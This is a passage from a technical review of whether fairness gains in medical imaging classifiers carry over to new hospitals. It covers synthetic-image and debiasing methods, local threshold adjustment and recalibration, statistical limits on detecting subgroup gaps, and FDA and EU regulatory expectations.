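But missing race labels rule out only some tests. All six datasets record sex and age, so researchers could debias a classifier for sex on any of them and measure its age gap on another. They could also debias for race on the Boston data and measure the sex gap on the Spanish or Vietnamese data. Xia and colleagues may not need any further training, since they could get the missing result by grouping their sex-debiased model's MIMIC-CXR predictions by race.

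Such tests matter because a new mix of patients can expose a gap that was hidden in the source data. Suppose the classifier that misses 60% of ill younger women moves to a hospital with 200 such patients instead of 50, and everything else stays the same. It now misses 180 of 600 ill women (30%) but still only 20% of ill men. The miss rate for younger patients also rises to 30%, against 20% for older ones. Both gaps have grown from zero to 10 percentage points, although the classifier is as accurate as before for each combination of sex and age.

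## Methods designed to keep fairness on new data, and adjustment at the new site

Developers can try to train a classifier that stays fair at any hospital, or each hospital can adjust the classifier using data from its own patients. Several teams report smaller fairness gaps on outside data with the first approach, but mostly in tests of their own methods. Local adjustment relies on fewer assumptions about how hospitals differ, but it needs labelled local data, which many hospitals lack for their smaller subgroups.

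### Filling gaps in the training data with synthetic images

Resampling repeatedly shows a network the same few images from a small subgroup. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2024) instead creates new images with a *diffusion model*. Researchers train such a model by adding noise to real images and teaching it to predict that noise. The trained model can then start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until an image appears. If the model is also given each patient's diagnosis and sex during training, users can later request, for example, an X-ray of a woman with fluid in the lungs.

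The method has three steps:

1. Train the diffusion model on labelled source images, plus unlabelled images if there are any. Zeros stand in for missing labels.
2. Generate images with each value of the attribute equally often, keeping every diagnosis as common as in the real data.
3. Train the classifier on a mixture of real and synthetic images.

If a share α of the images is real, the last step minimizes

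$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{synthetic}}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big].$$

Ktena and colleagues choose α on validation data. In their theoretical argument, they assume that images of patients with the same diagnosis and attribute have the same distribution in the training data as in the balanced population they want to imitate. This can hold when only the mix of patients changes, but not when a hospital uses a different scanner, so the argument doesn't explain gains at hospitals with different equipment.

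The chest X-ray experiment is the clearest test of transfer, because neither the diffusion model nor the classifier was trained on images from the target dataset. Ktena and colleagues trained both on 201,055 CheXpert images and tested the classifier on 17,723 NIH images for five conditions. Average AUROC was 5.2% higher than with ordinary training, and the AUROC gap between the sexes was 44.6% smaller. The gap shrank by 0.031, which implies a drop from about 0.07 to 0.04.

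The diffusion model in this experiment received only the diagnosis, and the classifier trained on synthetic images alone. Balancing the sexes therefore can't explain the smaller sex gap. The race gap shrank by 31.7% within CheXpert, but the NIH dataset has no race labels, so that gain couldn't be tested there.

For skin images, the researchers trained on US cases and tested on 6,639 images from Australia. They measured sensitivity for three skin cancers and made the task harder by limiting the training set to at most 100 images of men. Compared with ordinary training, adding synthetic images conditioned on diagnosis and sex raised sensitivity by 27.3% on the US data and 63.5% on the Australian data. It also reduced the gap between men and women on the Australian images by a factor of 7.5.

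However, the diffusion model had trained on unlabelled images from the Australian dataset. A hospital wanting the same result would have to supply its own images before training, so the method adapts to a known target. The researchers had no skin tone labels for either outside skin dataset.

The third experiment, on microscope images of lymph nodes, measured fairness between hospitals instead of patient groups. Synthetic images reduced the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served training hospitals by 20 percentage points according to the paper's text, and by 30 according to its summary table. The paper reports no fairness gap for outside hospitals, because one was used to select the model, which left only one for testing. With synthetic images, accuracy at the test hospital was 48.5% higher than with unaltered images, but only 3.2% higher than with simple random colour changes.

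Three dermatologists checked whether the synthetic skin images were medically believable. They considered half of the 488 images they saw good enough for a diagnosis. Their first-choice diagnosis matched the condition the image was meant to show for 56% of the synthetic images, compared with 54% for dermatologists who judged real images of the same conditions.

### Two newer ways of generating images

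*CIPHER*, from a different team, provides a rough check of the chest X-ray result, since one of its comparison methods also generates X-rays from the diagnosis alone. On MIMIC-CXR, this method and others that generate images in only one way often raised average AUROC without reliably shrinking the gaps by age and race. The check is rough because *CIPHER* used only 14,138 real training images, mixed them equally with synthetic ones, and did not measure the sex gap.

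The full CIPHER method combines four kinds of synthetic image. Two start from noise, one with only the disease specified and the other with the patient's attributes specified as well. The other two start from a real patient's X-ray and change either the attribute or the disease, keeping the rest of the image as close to the original as possible. To make these edits, the method first finds a sequence of denoising steps that reproduces the real image, then runs it again with an edited text description.

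Compared with generating images from the disease alone, the combination reduced the largest AUROC gap on MIMIC-CXR by 3.8 points (35.8%) across age groups and 2.8 points (43.7%) across racial groups, which implies remaining gaps of about 7 and 4 points. Average AUROC rose by only 0.1 points. The paper shows the comparison with ordinary training only in a chart. It also claims reductions of 8.5% to 61.6% "under distribution shift", but both figures come from skin images tested within a single dataset.

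*FairGen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to generate synthetic images. It samples rare combinations of attribute and disease more often, and adds a loss term meant to keep images of different groups distinct. Physicians choose which of two candidate images better shows a disease, and further training teaches the model to produce images like the ones they prefer. The classifier then trains on real and synthetic images, with more weight on subgroups for which its validation accuracy is low.

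Within the Fitzpatrick17k skin dataset, this generation method lowered the paper's score for unequal true-positive rates across skin tones from 7.56 to 2.70. On chest X-rays, the corresponding score between the sexes fell only from 0.61 to 0.49, and four of the five other generation methods did better.

Li and colleagues also tested their method on three outside datasets, where they report trade-offs between fairness measures rather than an advantage on all of them. These experiments provide little evidence about whether a fairness gain carries over, because the team defined each outside task separately to fit the available labels. For brain scans, the original task was to detect dementia, with age as the attribute. The outside task was to predict a patient's age group, with sex as the attribute, and a dementia classifier can't do that. For chest X-rays, the attribute changed from sex to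 race. The results are therefore better evidence that the method can work on other datasets than that a finished classifier stays fair at another hospital.

### Changing what the network relies on

Xia and colleagues start from CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions so that an image and a matching text have similar representations. Their method, DualFairVL, leaves CLIP's own weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. It first turns a text that names the diagnosis into a vector *z_d*, and a text that names the sensitive attribute into a vector *z_s*. It then subtracts part of what the two share:

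$$\hat z_d = z_d - \frac{z_s^\top z_d}{\lVert z_s\rVert^2+\alpha}\; z_s.$$

With α = 0, the new diagnosis vector would be orthogonal to the attribute vector. A positive α removes less of what the two vectors share, which protects the medically useful part. The vectors then guide two branches of the network, one extracting disease features from the image and the other demographic features. Another loss term pushes the features of the two branches apart, and only the disease branch makes the diagnosis.

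*SWiFT* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead repairs an already trained classifier. It estimates how strongly each weight in the network affects the diagnosis and how strongly it affects the difference between subgroups. It then trains the network further, making large changes to weights that mostly affect the difference and small changes to weights that matter for diagnosis. Finally, it resets the most biased weights in the last layer to zero and retrains that layer.

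Both teams tested on chest X-rays from other hospitals, using the same attribute for debiasing and testing. The table gives equalized odds gaps on the target data in percentage points. The diseases and baselines differ between the methods, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Method and network | Source → target | Attribute | Ordinary training | Debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualFairVL, CLIP | CheXpert → MIMIC-CXR | sex | 8.0 | 4.6 |
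| DualFairVL, CLIP | CheXpert → MIMIC-CXR | race | 9.9 | 3.4 |
| SWiFT, ResNet-50 | MIMIC-CXR → CheXpert | age | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| SWiFT, DenseNet-121 | MIMIC-CXR → CheXpert | age | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| SWiFT, ResNet-50 | MIMIC-CXR → NIH | age | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| SWiFT, DenseNet-121 | MIMIC-CXR → NIH | age | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| SWiFT, ResNet-50 | MIMIC-CXR → NIH | sex | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| SWiFT, DenseNet-121 | MIMIC-CXR → NIH | sex | 2.7 | 2.7 |

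DualFairVL had the largest gains. It roughly halved the demographic parity gap for sex, reduced the gap for race by more than two thirds, and raised AUROC by almost three points. It also reduced the equalized odds gap between the sexes from 14.4 to 12.7 points on skin images from Barcelona and from 10.4 to 5.6 points on those from New York.

Two things weaken the chest X-ray evidence. Every method that Xia and colleagues tested, with or without debiasing, had a much smaller equalized odds gap on MIMIC-CXR than on CheXpert, so something other than debiasing must account for much of DualFairVL's low figure on MIMIC-CXR. Its sex gap was 18.3 points on CheXpert and 4.6 on MIMIC-CXR. The paper's comparison with similar methods also contains four sets of three results that are repeated, identical to two decimals, under a different method or attribute. These are probably copying errors. They don't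 involve DualFairVL or the ordinary CLIP model in the table, but they are a reason for caution until someone else repeats the experiment.

SWiFT's gains depend on the network. It halved the age gap on CheXpert with ResNet-50, but with DenseNet-121 it reduced the gap by 0.6 points, less than the variation between training runs. On the NIH data, the demographic parity gap between the sexes grew by 0.9 points with both networks. AUROC barely changed in any of these tests.

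### A new camera instead of a new hospital

When a classifier is tested at another hospital, its fairness gap could change because of the patients or the equipment. *FairDomain* (Tian, Wen and colleagues, 2024) separates the two by using two kinds of retinal image of the same 10,000 patients at one eye hospital. The researchers trained glaucoma classifiers on one kind of image from 8,000 patients and tested them on the other kind from the remaining 2,000.

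Their method adds an *attention* module, which decides how much weight each part of the image gets. It computes a query *Q* from the patient's attribute, and keys *K* and values *V* from the image:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{D}}\right)V,$$

where *D* is a scaling constant. Parts of the image whose keys match the query get more weight. The classifier therefore needs to know each patient's sex, race or ethnicity when it makes a diagnosis.

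With ordinary training, AUROC fell from 0.803 on the original kind of image to 0.537 on the new kind, which is close to random guessing. The AUROC gaps between groups also shrank, from 8.5 to 4.4 points by race and from 7.9 to 3.8 points by ethnicity, because the classifier now performed poorly for almost everyone.

Tian and colleagues added their module to invariant risk minimization, a general method for training classifiers that work across datasets. The ethnicity gap was 11.9 points without the module and 10.0 with it, but the small gaps by race and gender grew slightly. Only about 80 of the test patients were Hispanic, so a difference of two points could easily be chance. Compared with ordinary training, the combined method more than doubled the ethnicity gap, but it raised AUROC for both groups, from 0.50 to 0.58 for Hispanic patients and from 0.54 to 0.68 for the others.

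An and colleagues' fair consistency regularization also addresses changes in the images themselves, but it uses unlabelled images from the target dataset. It trains the network to give the same prediction for differently altered versions of one image, and balances this training across groups so that the majority doesn't dominate it. They tested the method on synthetic images, photographs of faces and census data, so its value for medical images is untested.

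### Adjusting the classifier at the hospital that uses it

A hospital can adjust a classifier in several ways, which need different amounts of local data.

| Adjustment | What the hospital needs | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds by subgroup | confirmed diagnoses for a sample of each subgroup, and the subgroup of every later patient | the balance between missed cases and false alarms |
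| Recalibration | confirmed diagnoses for a sample, or only the local disease frequency if nothing else has changed | the risk that each score stands for |
| Fine-tuning | labelled images, often thousands | how the network reads and ranks images |
| Local training | a large labelled dataset | the whole classifier |

Suppose a hospital installs a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 and checks it on 1,000 younger and 1,000 older patients with confirmed diagnoses. Its scanner makes disease harder to recognize in older patients, as in the earlier example. The hospital compares the developer's threshold with a lower one. (All figures are invented.)

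| Threshold | Younger, ill and flagged | Younger, healthy but flagged | Older, ill and flagged | Older, healthy but flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 160 of 200 (80%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 280 of 400 (70%) | 60 of 600 (10%) |
| 0.4 | 176 of 200 (88%) | 144 of 800 (18%) | 320 of 400 (80%) | 108 of 600 (18%) |

If the hospital lowers the threshold to 0.4 for older patients only, the classifier detects 80% of the ill in both groups. It finds 40 more ill patients but also raises 48 more false alarms. The false-positive rate is now 18% for older patients and 10% for younger ones, so a gap in false positives has replaced the gap in detection. No pair of thresholds in the table makes both rates equal across the groups, because the scores separate ill from healthy patients less well in the older group. Improving that separation requires better images or further training.

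*Recalibration* converts the classifier's scores into risks that match local patients. A common method fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to local data:

$$\log\frac{s'}{1-s'} = a + b\,\log\frac{s}{1-s},$$

where *s* is the old score and *s′* the new one. If disease has become more common among older patients and nothing else has changed, *b* is 1 and *a* is the logarithm of the factor by which their odds of disease have grown. In the earlier example, where prevalence rose from 20% to 40%, this factor was about 2.7.

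Recalibration can make error rates differ between groups. In that example, the change in disease frequency alone left both error rates equal across the two groups. With a threshold of 0.5 on the recalibrated scores, the hospital would flag older patients whose old score was only 0.27, while younger patients would still need 0.5. It would then detect a larger share of ill older patients than of ill younger ones, and cause more false alarms among older patients. A hospital therefore has to choose between scores that mean the same thing in both groups and equal error rates. The correction for prevalence shifts described earlier, which aims at demographic parity, involves a similar choice.

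Neither new thresholds nor recalibration with a positive *b* changes the order in which the classifier ranks patients within a subgroup, so they could not have fixed the glaucoma classifier with an AUROC of 0.537. *Fine-tuning*, which continues training on local images, can improve the ranking, but it doesn't make a classifier fairer by itself. When Yan and colleagues fine-tuned a skin classifier on data with equal numbers of light- and dark-skinned patients, its equalized odds gap on an outside dataset rose from 11.3 to 14.1 points. With SWiFT, the gap fell to 6.4 points. Their fine-tuning images came from the source dataset, so the experiment doesn't show how fine-tuning on local images would have changed the gap.

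The lymph node experiment of Ktena and colleagues comes closer to that situation. They varied the number of labelled images from two of the three training hospitals, while the diffusion model also used unlabelled images from all three. With one to ten labelled images from each of the two hospitals, their method matched the accuracy that ordinary training reached with 1,000. This would help a hospital that has many images but few confirmed diagnoses. However, lymph node slides differ between hospitals mainly in how laboratories stain them, and differences between chest X-ray datasets may be harder to learn from so few labels.

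### Objections to local adjustment

Small subgroups are the most serious practical problem. To estimate a true-positive rate of about 80% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about 250 ill patients from the subgroup:

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.05^2} \approx 246.$$

If the subgroup makes up 10% of patients and 5% of its members have the disease, a random sample would need about 50,000 patients. Hospitals can reduce this number by seeking out confirmed cases, or by pooling data with hospitals that use the same scanner and serve similar patients. They can also limit how far a small subgroup's threshold may move from the common one, so that a few unusual patients don't determine it. These remedies all rely on some of the assumptions that local data was meant to avoid.

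Many hospitals also don't record race or ethnicity for every patient. They could collect it for a test sample to measure a gap, but applying different thresholds later requires knowing each new patient's group. Fine-tuning with a fairness penalty typically needs the attribute only during training.

The law may also restrict separate thresholds. In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, sex or age in health programmes that receive federal funding. A hospital that applies a lower threshold to one racial group treats patients with the same score differently because of race, which may raise legal concerns even if the aim is to miss fewer ill patients. European data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, which makes gaps between ethnic groups harder to measure.

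One way to address both problems is to lower the threshold for everyone. In the example, a common threshold of 0.4 also lets the classifier detect 80% of ill older patients, without using anyone's age. The detection rate for younger patients rises to 88%, leaving a gap of 8 percentage points, but no ill patient is worse off than before. The change also causes 64 additional false alarms among younger patients, on top of the 48 among older ones.

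Local adjustment gives every hospital its own version of the classifier, which someone has to test, document and check again whenever the scanner or the patients change. This takes fairly little work if hospitals change only thresholds or calibration, since they can all share one network, but much more if they fine-tune the classifier or train it locally. Small clinics may not be able to do fine-tuning or local training, and their patients may differ most from those in the training data.

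### What each approach assumes, and who has tested it

A classifier meant to stay fair anywhere depends on some similarity between the source and target data. SWiFT can help at a new hospital only if the weights that cause a fairness gap there also cause one on the source data. DualFairVL assumes that the link between a text such as "female" and certain image features still holds for images from new equipment. Synthetic images can prepare a classifier only for variation that the diffusion model has learned to produce. The proof by Singh and colleagues implies that source data alone can't confirm any of these assumptions.

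Local adjustment assumes that the new hospital's sample represents its future patients and that the diagnoses in the sample are correct. The hospital can check both assumptions, for example by reviewing a few hundred diagnoses and repeating the measurement each year. The method doesn't require any assumption about how the new hospital differs from the original one.

There are few independent tests of the methods meant to work on any dataset. Zong and colleagues found no method significantly better than ordinary training, but their benchmark predates all the medical imaging methods in this section. In the most direct retest, Xia and colleagues applied FairDomain to chest X-rays from a new hospital, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the fairness method. FairDomain's equalized odds gap on MIMIC-CXR was 9.5 points by sex and 13.2 by race. An ordinary vision network of similar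 size had larger gaps (12.7 and 13.9), but an ordinary fine-tuned CLIP model had smaller ones (8.0 and 9.9).

The evidence for local adjustment is more independent but less direct. Yang and colleagues closed gaps within MIMIC-CXR, which suggests that a large hospital might do the same by training on its own patients. But Zhang and colleagues found losses on the same data, which suggests that the result depends on the method and the measure. In an intensive care example from Schrouff and colleagues, a correction fitted in general units widened the age gap in cardiac units, so there is reason to fit such corrections where the hospital will use them. None of these studies compared a locally adjusted classifier with one designed to stay fair anywhere, at the same hospital and with the same patients.

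## What results on the training distribution can and cannot show

Without such comparisons, a hospital may have to judge a classifier by its developer's own results, which often come from held-out patients at the hospitals that supplied the training images. Suppose a developer reports that a debiased classifier misses 20% of ill women and 21% of ill men. This establishes that the gap is small for patients like those in the source dataset, at the developer's threshold and with the dataset's labels and categories. To conclude that it will be just as small at another hospital, the developer has to assume that:

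1. the test included enough ill women and men to rule out a large gap;
2. both hospitals use the same threshold;
3. errors in the labels neither hide nor create a gap at either hospital;
4. both hospitals sort patients into subgroups in the same way;
5. the patients in the dataset are typical of the source hospital's patients;
6. images of ill women look the same at both hospitals, and so do images of ill men.

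A developer can use source data to check the first assumption and parts of the third and fifth. Checking the last assumption requires data from the other hospital.

Unfavourable results on source data take fewer assumptions to interpret than favourable ones. If a classifier misses twice as many ill women as ill men at the source, it already fails patients there. A developer also has little reason to try a debiasing method elsewhere if it narrows gaps on source data only by worsening performance for the better-served groups.

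### How many ill patients it takes to see a gap

Suppose a test includes 100 ill patients from each of two subgroups, and the classifier misses about 20% of them. The 95% interval for the gap in false-negative rates then extends this far on either side of the measured value:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times 0.8}{100}+\frac{0.2\times 0.8}{100}}\approx 0.11.$$

The test can't distinguish a 5-point gap from no gap because its uncertainty is 11 percentage points either way. It would need about 1,100 ill patients in each subgroup to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 20% and 25%.

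Determining whether a gap has changed is even harder. If the source and target tests each include 100 ill patients per subgroup, the interval for the change extends 16 points either way. A study of this size that finds "no significant change" has therefore not shown that fairness carried over.

Comparing two classifiers on the same patients is more precise because both tend to miss the same difficult cases. But if they disagree about 10 of the 100 ill patients in each subgroup, the confidence interval for the difference between their subgroup gaps is still about 9 points either way, which is too wide to detect a 5-point gain.

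Small samples also make fair classifiers look unfair. If two subgroups have 100 ill patients each and the true gap between them is zero, the absolute size of the measured gap will average 4.5 points. With five such subgroups, the gap between the best and worst will average about 9 points.

These figures assume one image per patient. Chest X-ray datasets often contain several, and a classifier that misses a disease in one image is more likely to miss it in that patient's other images. If the 100 images in each subgroup come from 20 patients, and the correlation between errors on the same patient's images is 0.5, the interval grows from 11 to 19 points either way.

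Tests of commercial products have the same problem. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, calculated that comparing tuberculosis detection between the sexes would require at least 2,798 patients, assuming 10% had tuberculosis and the target sensitivity was 90%. The study they used as an example had 1,232. They estimated that 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets may be too small for such a comparison.

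They also calculated how badly a subgroup could fare without lowering the overall result. If overall sensitivity is S and the subgroup makes up a share *x* of the ill patients, its sensitivity can be as low as

$$S_{\min}=1-\frac{1-S}{x}.$$

One chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84%, and 47% of patients were women, so its sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. If a subgroup makes up 14% of patients with the disease, a classifier could miss every case in that subgroup and still have an overall sensitivity of 86%. These figures are worst cases, not estimates. Walston and colleagues also used the subgroup's share of all patients rather than its share of patients with the disease, which gives the right answer only if the disease is equally common in every subgroup.

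### A gap closed at one threshold

Debiasing can close a gap in sensitivity between subgroups at the developer's threshold but leave it open at other thresholds. In an invented example, the raw scores of ill patients are normally distributed, with a mean and standard deviation both equal to 1 in subgroup A and 1.5 in subgroup B. If the classifier flags scores above 0, it detects 84% of ill patients in both subgroups, but if the threshold is raised to 1, it detects 50% in A and 63% in B.

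| Threshold | Missed in A | Missed in B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2% | 5% | 3 |
| 0 | 16% | 16% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 37% | 13 |

A developer who tests the classifier only at a threshold of 0 will report no gap between groups A and B. A hospital with few radiologists might raise the threshold to 1 to reduce false alarms. The classifier would then miss far more ill patients in A than in B, even if the hospital's patients and images were identical to the developer's.

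Developers can detect this problem with source data alone by reporting each subgroup's error rates at every threshold a hospital might reasonably choose. They should also set the main threshold on validation patients, because choosing it on test patients can make the gap look smaller than it is.

### Labels that hide a gap

If the program that extracts chest X-ray labels from radiologists' reports makes more mistakes for one subgroup, the labels can hide a real gap between subgroups. Suppose subgroups A and B each have 200 ill and 800 healthy patients. The reports on 40 of B's ill patients use cautious terms, such as "possible small effusion", and the program labels these patients healthy. The classifier detects only 12 of the 40, because their disease is hard to see.

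| | A | B, true diagnoses | B, labels from reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 200 | 200 | 160 |
| Ill and flagged | 160 (80%) | 140 (70%) | 128 (80%) |
| Healthy | 800 | 800 | 840 |
| Healthy but flagged | 80 (10%) | 80 (10%) | 92 (11%) |

The true gap in detection is 10 points, but the labels show none. If another hospital confirms its diagnoses with CT scans, the gap will appear there, and it will look as if fairness failed to carry over, even though the gap already existed at the source.

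Developers can look for such errors by having radiologists reread a sample of reports from each subgroup, as Zhang and colleagues did for "No Finding". Rereading reports would expose the error in the example, but not a disease that the original radiologist overlooked. Finding a missed disease requires a second reading of the image or a better test.

### Attributes recorded in different ways

Errors in the sensitive attribute usually make a gap look smaller. If a share *e* of the ill patients recorded in each of two subgroups really belong to the other, and these mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's errors, then

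$$\text{measured gap}=(1-2e)\times\text{true gap}.$$

A true gap of 10 points appears as 9 points at a hospital where 5% of the records are wrong, and as 6 points at one where 20% are wrong. Researchers comparing the two hospitals would wrongly conclude that the classifier was fairer at the second.

Skin tone subgroups are especially likely to be defined differently across datasets. The Fitzpatrick scale is the most common in dermatology and machine learning, but according to *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, its original purpose was to classify sensitivity to light. Other datasets may use the ten-shade Monk scale. Even raters using the same scale often disagree. In *Skin color representation in orthopedic literature*, a program and a dermatologist chose the same Fitzpatrick type for 45.7% of images, although they were within one type of each other for 90.7%.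 The program's ratings were darker on average, so replacing a dermatologist's ratings with a program's would move some patients into a different subgroup.

Researchers often report patients' race without saying how they determined it. Ong, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies*, examined 90 studies funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Of these, 41 reported patients' race, but only seven of the 41 described how the researchers had assessed it.

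### Who gets into the dataset

A dataset contains only patients who reached the hospital and had a scan. Ferrante and Echeveste point out that people with poorer access to care tend to seek help later, when their disease may be easier to detect. This can make a classifier look fair when it isn't.

Suppose the classifier detects 90% of advanced and 60% of early cases in subgroup A, but only 80% and 50% in subgroup B. If a third of A's cases and two thirds of B's are advanced, it detects 70% of ill patients in both. At a hospital where both subgroups have the same share of advanced cases, its detection rate would be 10 percentage points lower for B. Developers can look for such a gap by comparing patients at the same stage, if the dataset records the stage.

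Doctors also decide who gets the follow-up test that confirms a diagnosis, so some patients have no confirmed outcome. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) presents a method for estimating a model's error at a new site when this *selective labelling* occurs and the mix of patients also changes. The method needs data on patients from both sites, but it needs confirmed outcomes for only some patients at the original site and none at the new one.

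In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 source patients have clear signs on their images and 400 have faint ones. The classifier misclassifies 5% of patients with clear signs and 30% of those with faint signs. Doctors order the confirming test for 90% of patients with clear signs but only 25% of those with faint signs. At the target hospital, 60% of patients have faint signs.

| | Clear signs | Faint signs | Error rate overall |
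|---|---|---|---|
| Source patients with a confirmed diagnosis | 540 | 100 | 8.9% |
| All source patients | 600 | 400 | 15% |
| Share of target patients | 40% | 60% | 20% |

The developer would report an error rate of 8.9%, less than half the true rate at the target. The correction gives each confirmed patient a weight that makes up for both distortions:

$$\text{estimated target error}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in C}\frac{r(x_i)}{c(x_i)}\,L_i.$$

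Here *n* is the number of source patients, and the sum covers the set C of those with a confirmed diagnosis. L_i is the loss for patient *i*, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. r(x) is the share of target patients with features *x* divided by the share of source patients with those features, and c(x) is the probability that a source patient with features *x* has a confirmed diagnosis. Patients with clear signs get a weight of (0.4/0.6)/0.9, or about 0.74, and those with faint signs get (0.6/0.4)/0.25, or 6. When weighted, the 27 errors among patients with clear signs and the 30 among those with faint signs add up to 200 per 1,000 patients, which is the correct 20%.

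A developer can also get the same number by predicting the loss from each patient's features and averaging the predictions over the target patients. Ulichney and Coston combine the two calculations to correct the bias from estimating these quantities from data. On intensive care records, their estimates were closer to the true error than those of methods that correct for only one of the two problems.

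They study average loss rather than fairness, but a developer could apply the method within each subgroup. Calculating a false-negative rate requires two estimates: the share of patients who are ill and missed by the classifier, and the share who are ill.

The method requires four assumptions. First, among source patients with the same features, those with and without a confirmed diagnosis must be equally likely to be ill. Second, patients with the same features must have the same risk at both sites. Third, every kind of source patient must have some chance of getting a confirmed diagnosis. Fourth, no kind of patient can be far more common at the target than at the source. Nobody can test the first two assumptions directly from the data the method uses.

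All four are doubtful for medical images. Doctors order tests partly because of symptoms that an X-ray doesn't show. When a disease becomes more common, the risk associated with a given image changes, and a new scanner can produce images that never occur in the source data. The weights can also make the estimate unstable. In the example, 30 errors among 100 patients account for nine tenths of the result.

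### When a test at another hospital misleads

Testing at another hospital removes the need to assume that its images resemble the source images, but a single outside result can be a coincidence. As the earlier decomposition showed, the target gap is the source gap plus the unequal effect of the shift. In an invented example, an ordinary classifier's miss rate at the source is 6 percentage points higher for ill women than for ill men, a debiased classifier has no gap, and the shift has the same effect on both classifiers. At hospital 1, the shift adds 6 points to the miss rate of men only, so the ordinary classifier has no gap and the debiased one has a 6-point gap against men. At hospital 2, it adds 6 points to the miss rate of women only, so the gap against women is 12 points for the ordinary classifier and 6 for the debiased one.

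| | Source | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Debiased classifier | 0 | −6 | 6 |

Debiasing created a gap at hospital 1 and halved the gap at hospital 2. A study that tested at only one of these hospitals would give an accurate result for that hospital, but the result would not predict the gap at a third.

Tests on outside data can have all the same flaws as tests on the source data, including small samples, poor labels and selective follow-up. Some also use data that are barely independent of the training data. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, 40 of the 213 studies had external validation, but most of those 40 used another public benchmark, for example by training on the 2020 edition of a collection and testing on the 2021 edition. Few tested on patients from several independent hospitals.

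### How often studies test outside data and subgroups

*Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (Lundström-Imanov and Günalp, 2026) reviewed 78 studies of programs that recognize standard views of a fetus. About a third tested on data from a centre that had supplied no training images, where accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 points. Eleven studies compared results between groups of mothers, and five found significant accuracy gaps of more than 5 points. No study had set a fairness threshold in advance or tested a mitigation on new patients as they arrived. The review covered only studies that also examined explanations or uncertainty, so it may not represent the whole field.

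Walston and colleagues collected 545 studies that tested commercial radiology products on outside patients. Most described the patients' sex, age or race, but few broke down performance by any of them. Only eight reported both the number of patients and the performance for each racial or ethnic group. Neither newer studies nor manufacturer-funded studies were significantly more likely to report subgroup performance.

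In dermatology, *Use of AI in Identification of Sexually Transmitted Infections and Anogenital Dermatoses* found even fewer such tests.

| Field | Studies | Tested on outside data | Reported performance by subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial radiology products | 545 | all, as a condition of inclusion | 83 (15%) |
| Fetal ultrasound | 78 | 27 (35%) | 11 (14%) |
| Brain tumour MRI | 213 | 40 (19%) | not given |
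| Genital infections and skin diseases | 140 | 8 (6%), including prospective data | 5 (4%), by skin tone |

The first row shows that testing on outside patients reveals little about fairness if researchers report only average performance. Dermatology studies that looked beyond the average have found gaps. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* pooled 18 studies and found that accuracy tended to be lower for darker skin and performance fell in community clinics and on smartphone photographs.

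In some fields, readers often can't tell which racial or ethnic groups a study included. Ong and colleagues found that only 36% of 268 ophthalmology studies from 2020 to 2023 reported race, ethnicity or ancestry.

### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medical device may be sold. Its most relevant document is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft of non-binding recommendations for manufacturers. The FDA had not finalized the draft by October 2026, when it listed doing so among its top priorities for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

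The draft covers several of the problems described above. According to Mondaq's legal summary *AI may make your device more efficient*, the FDA recommends validating performance on data from sites that did not supply training data, and planning the subgroup analysis in advance. The trade publication MedTech Dive adds that the agency wants validation data to represent the intended patients, and manufacturers to explain how they ensured that results generalize across patient populations and clinical sites. The recommendations also include monitoring a device's performance after it goes on sale.

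A manufacturer that follows this advice would produce much of the missing evidence, but a device can be on the market without it. Walston and colleagues note that FDA approval and the European CE mark indicate that a product performs appropriately for its intended use, but not that it is safe and unbiased for particular subgroups. Manufacturers also don't have to publish the evidence they submit. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials.

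The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), now final, covers plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a device in advance. The FDA can then authorize those changes without a new submission for each one. This could make it easier to adjust a classifier to individual hospitals after sale. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor devices based on generative AI.

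In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to evaluate a device clinically and to monitor it after sale. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. Its Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for possible biases and to use data that reflect the geographical setting in which the system will operate. It also lets them process sensitive data such as ethnic origin, under strict conditions, when they need it to detect and correct bias. Neither law sets a maximum fairness gap or a minimum number of outside hospitals for testing. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act applies its high-risk duties to medical devices only from August 2027.

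Hospitals can ask for more than regulators do. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, Runquist (2026) urges hospital leaders to demand transparency from vendors before they buy, and offers a checklist and sample contract clauses. Runquist also says that federal requirements in the United States are being narrowed.

### A minimal protocol

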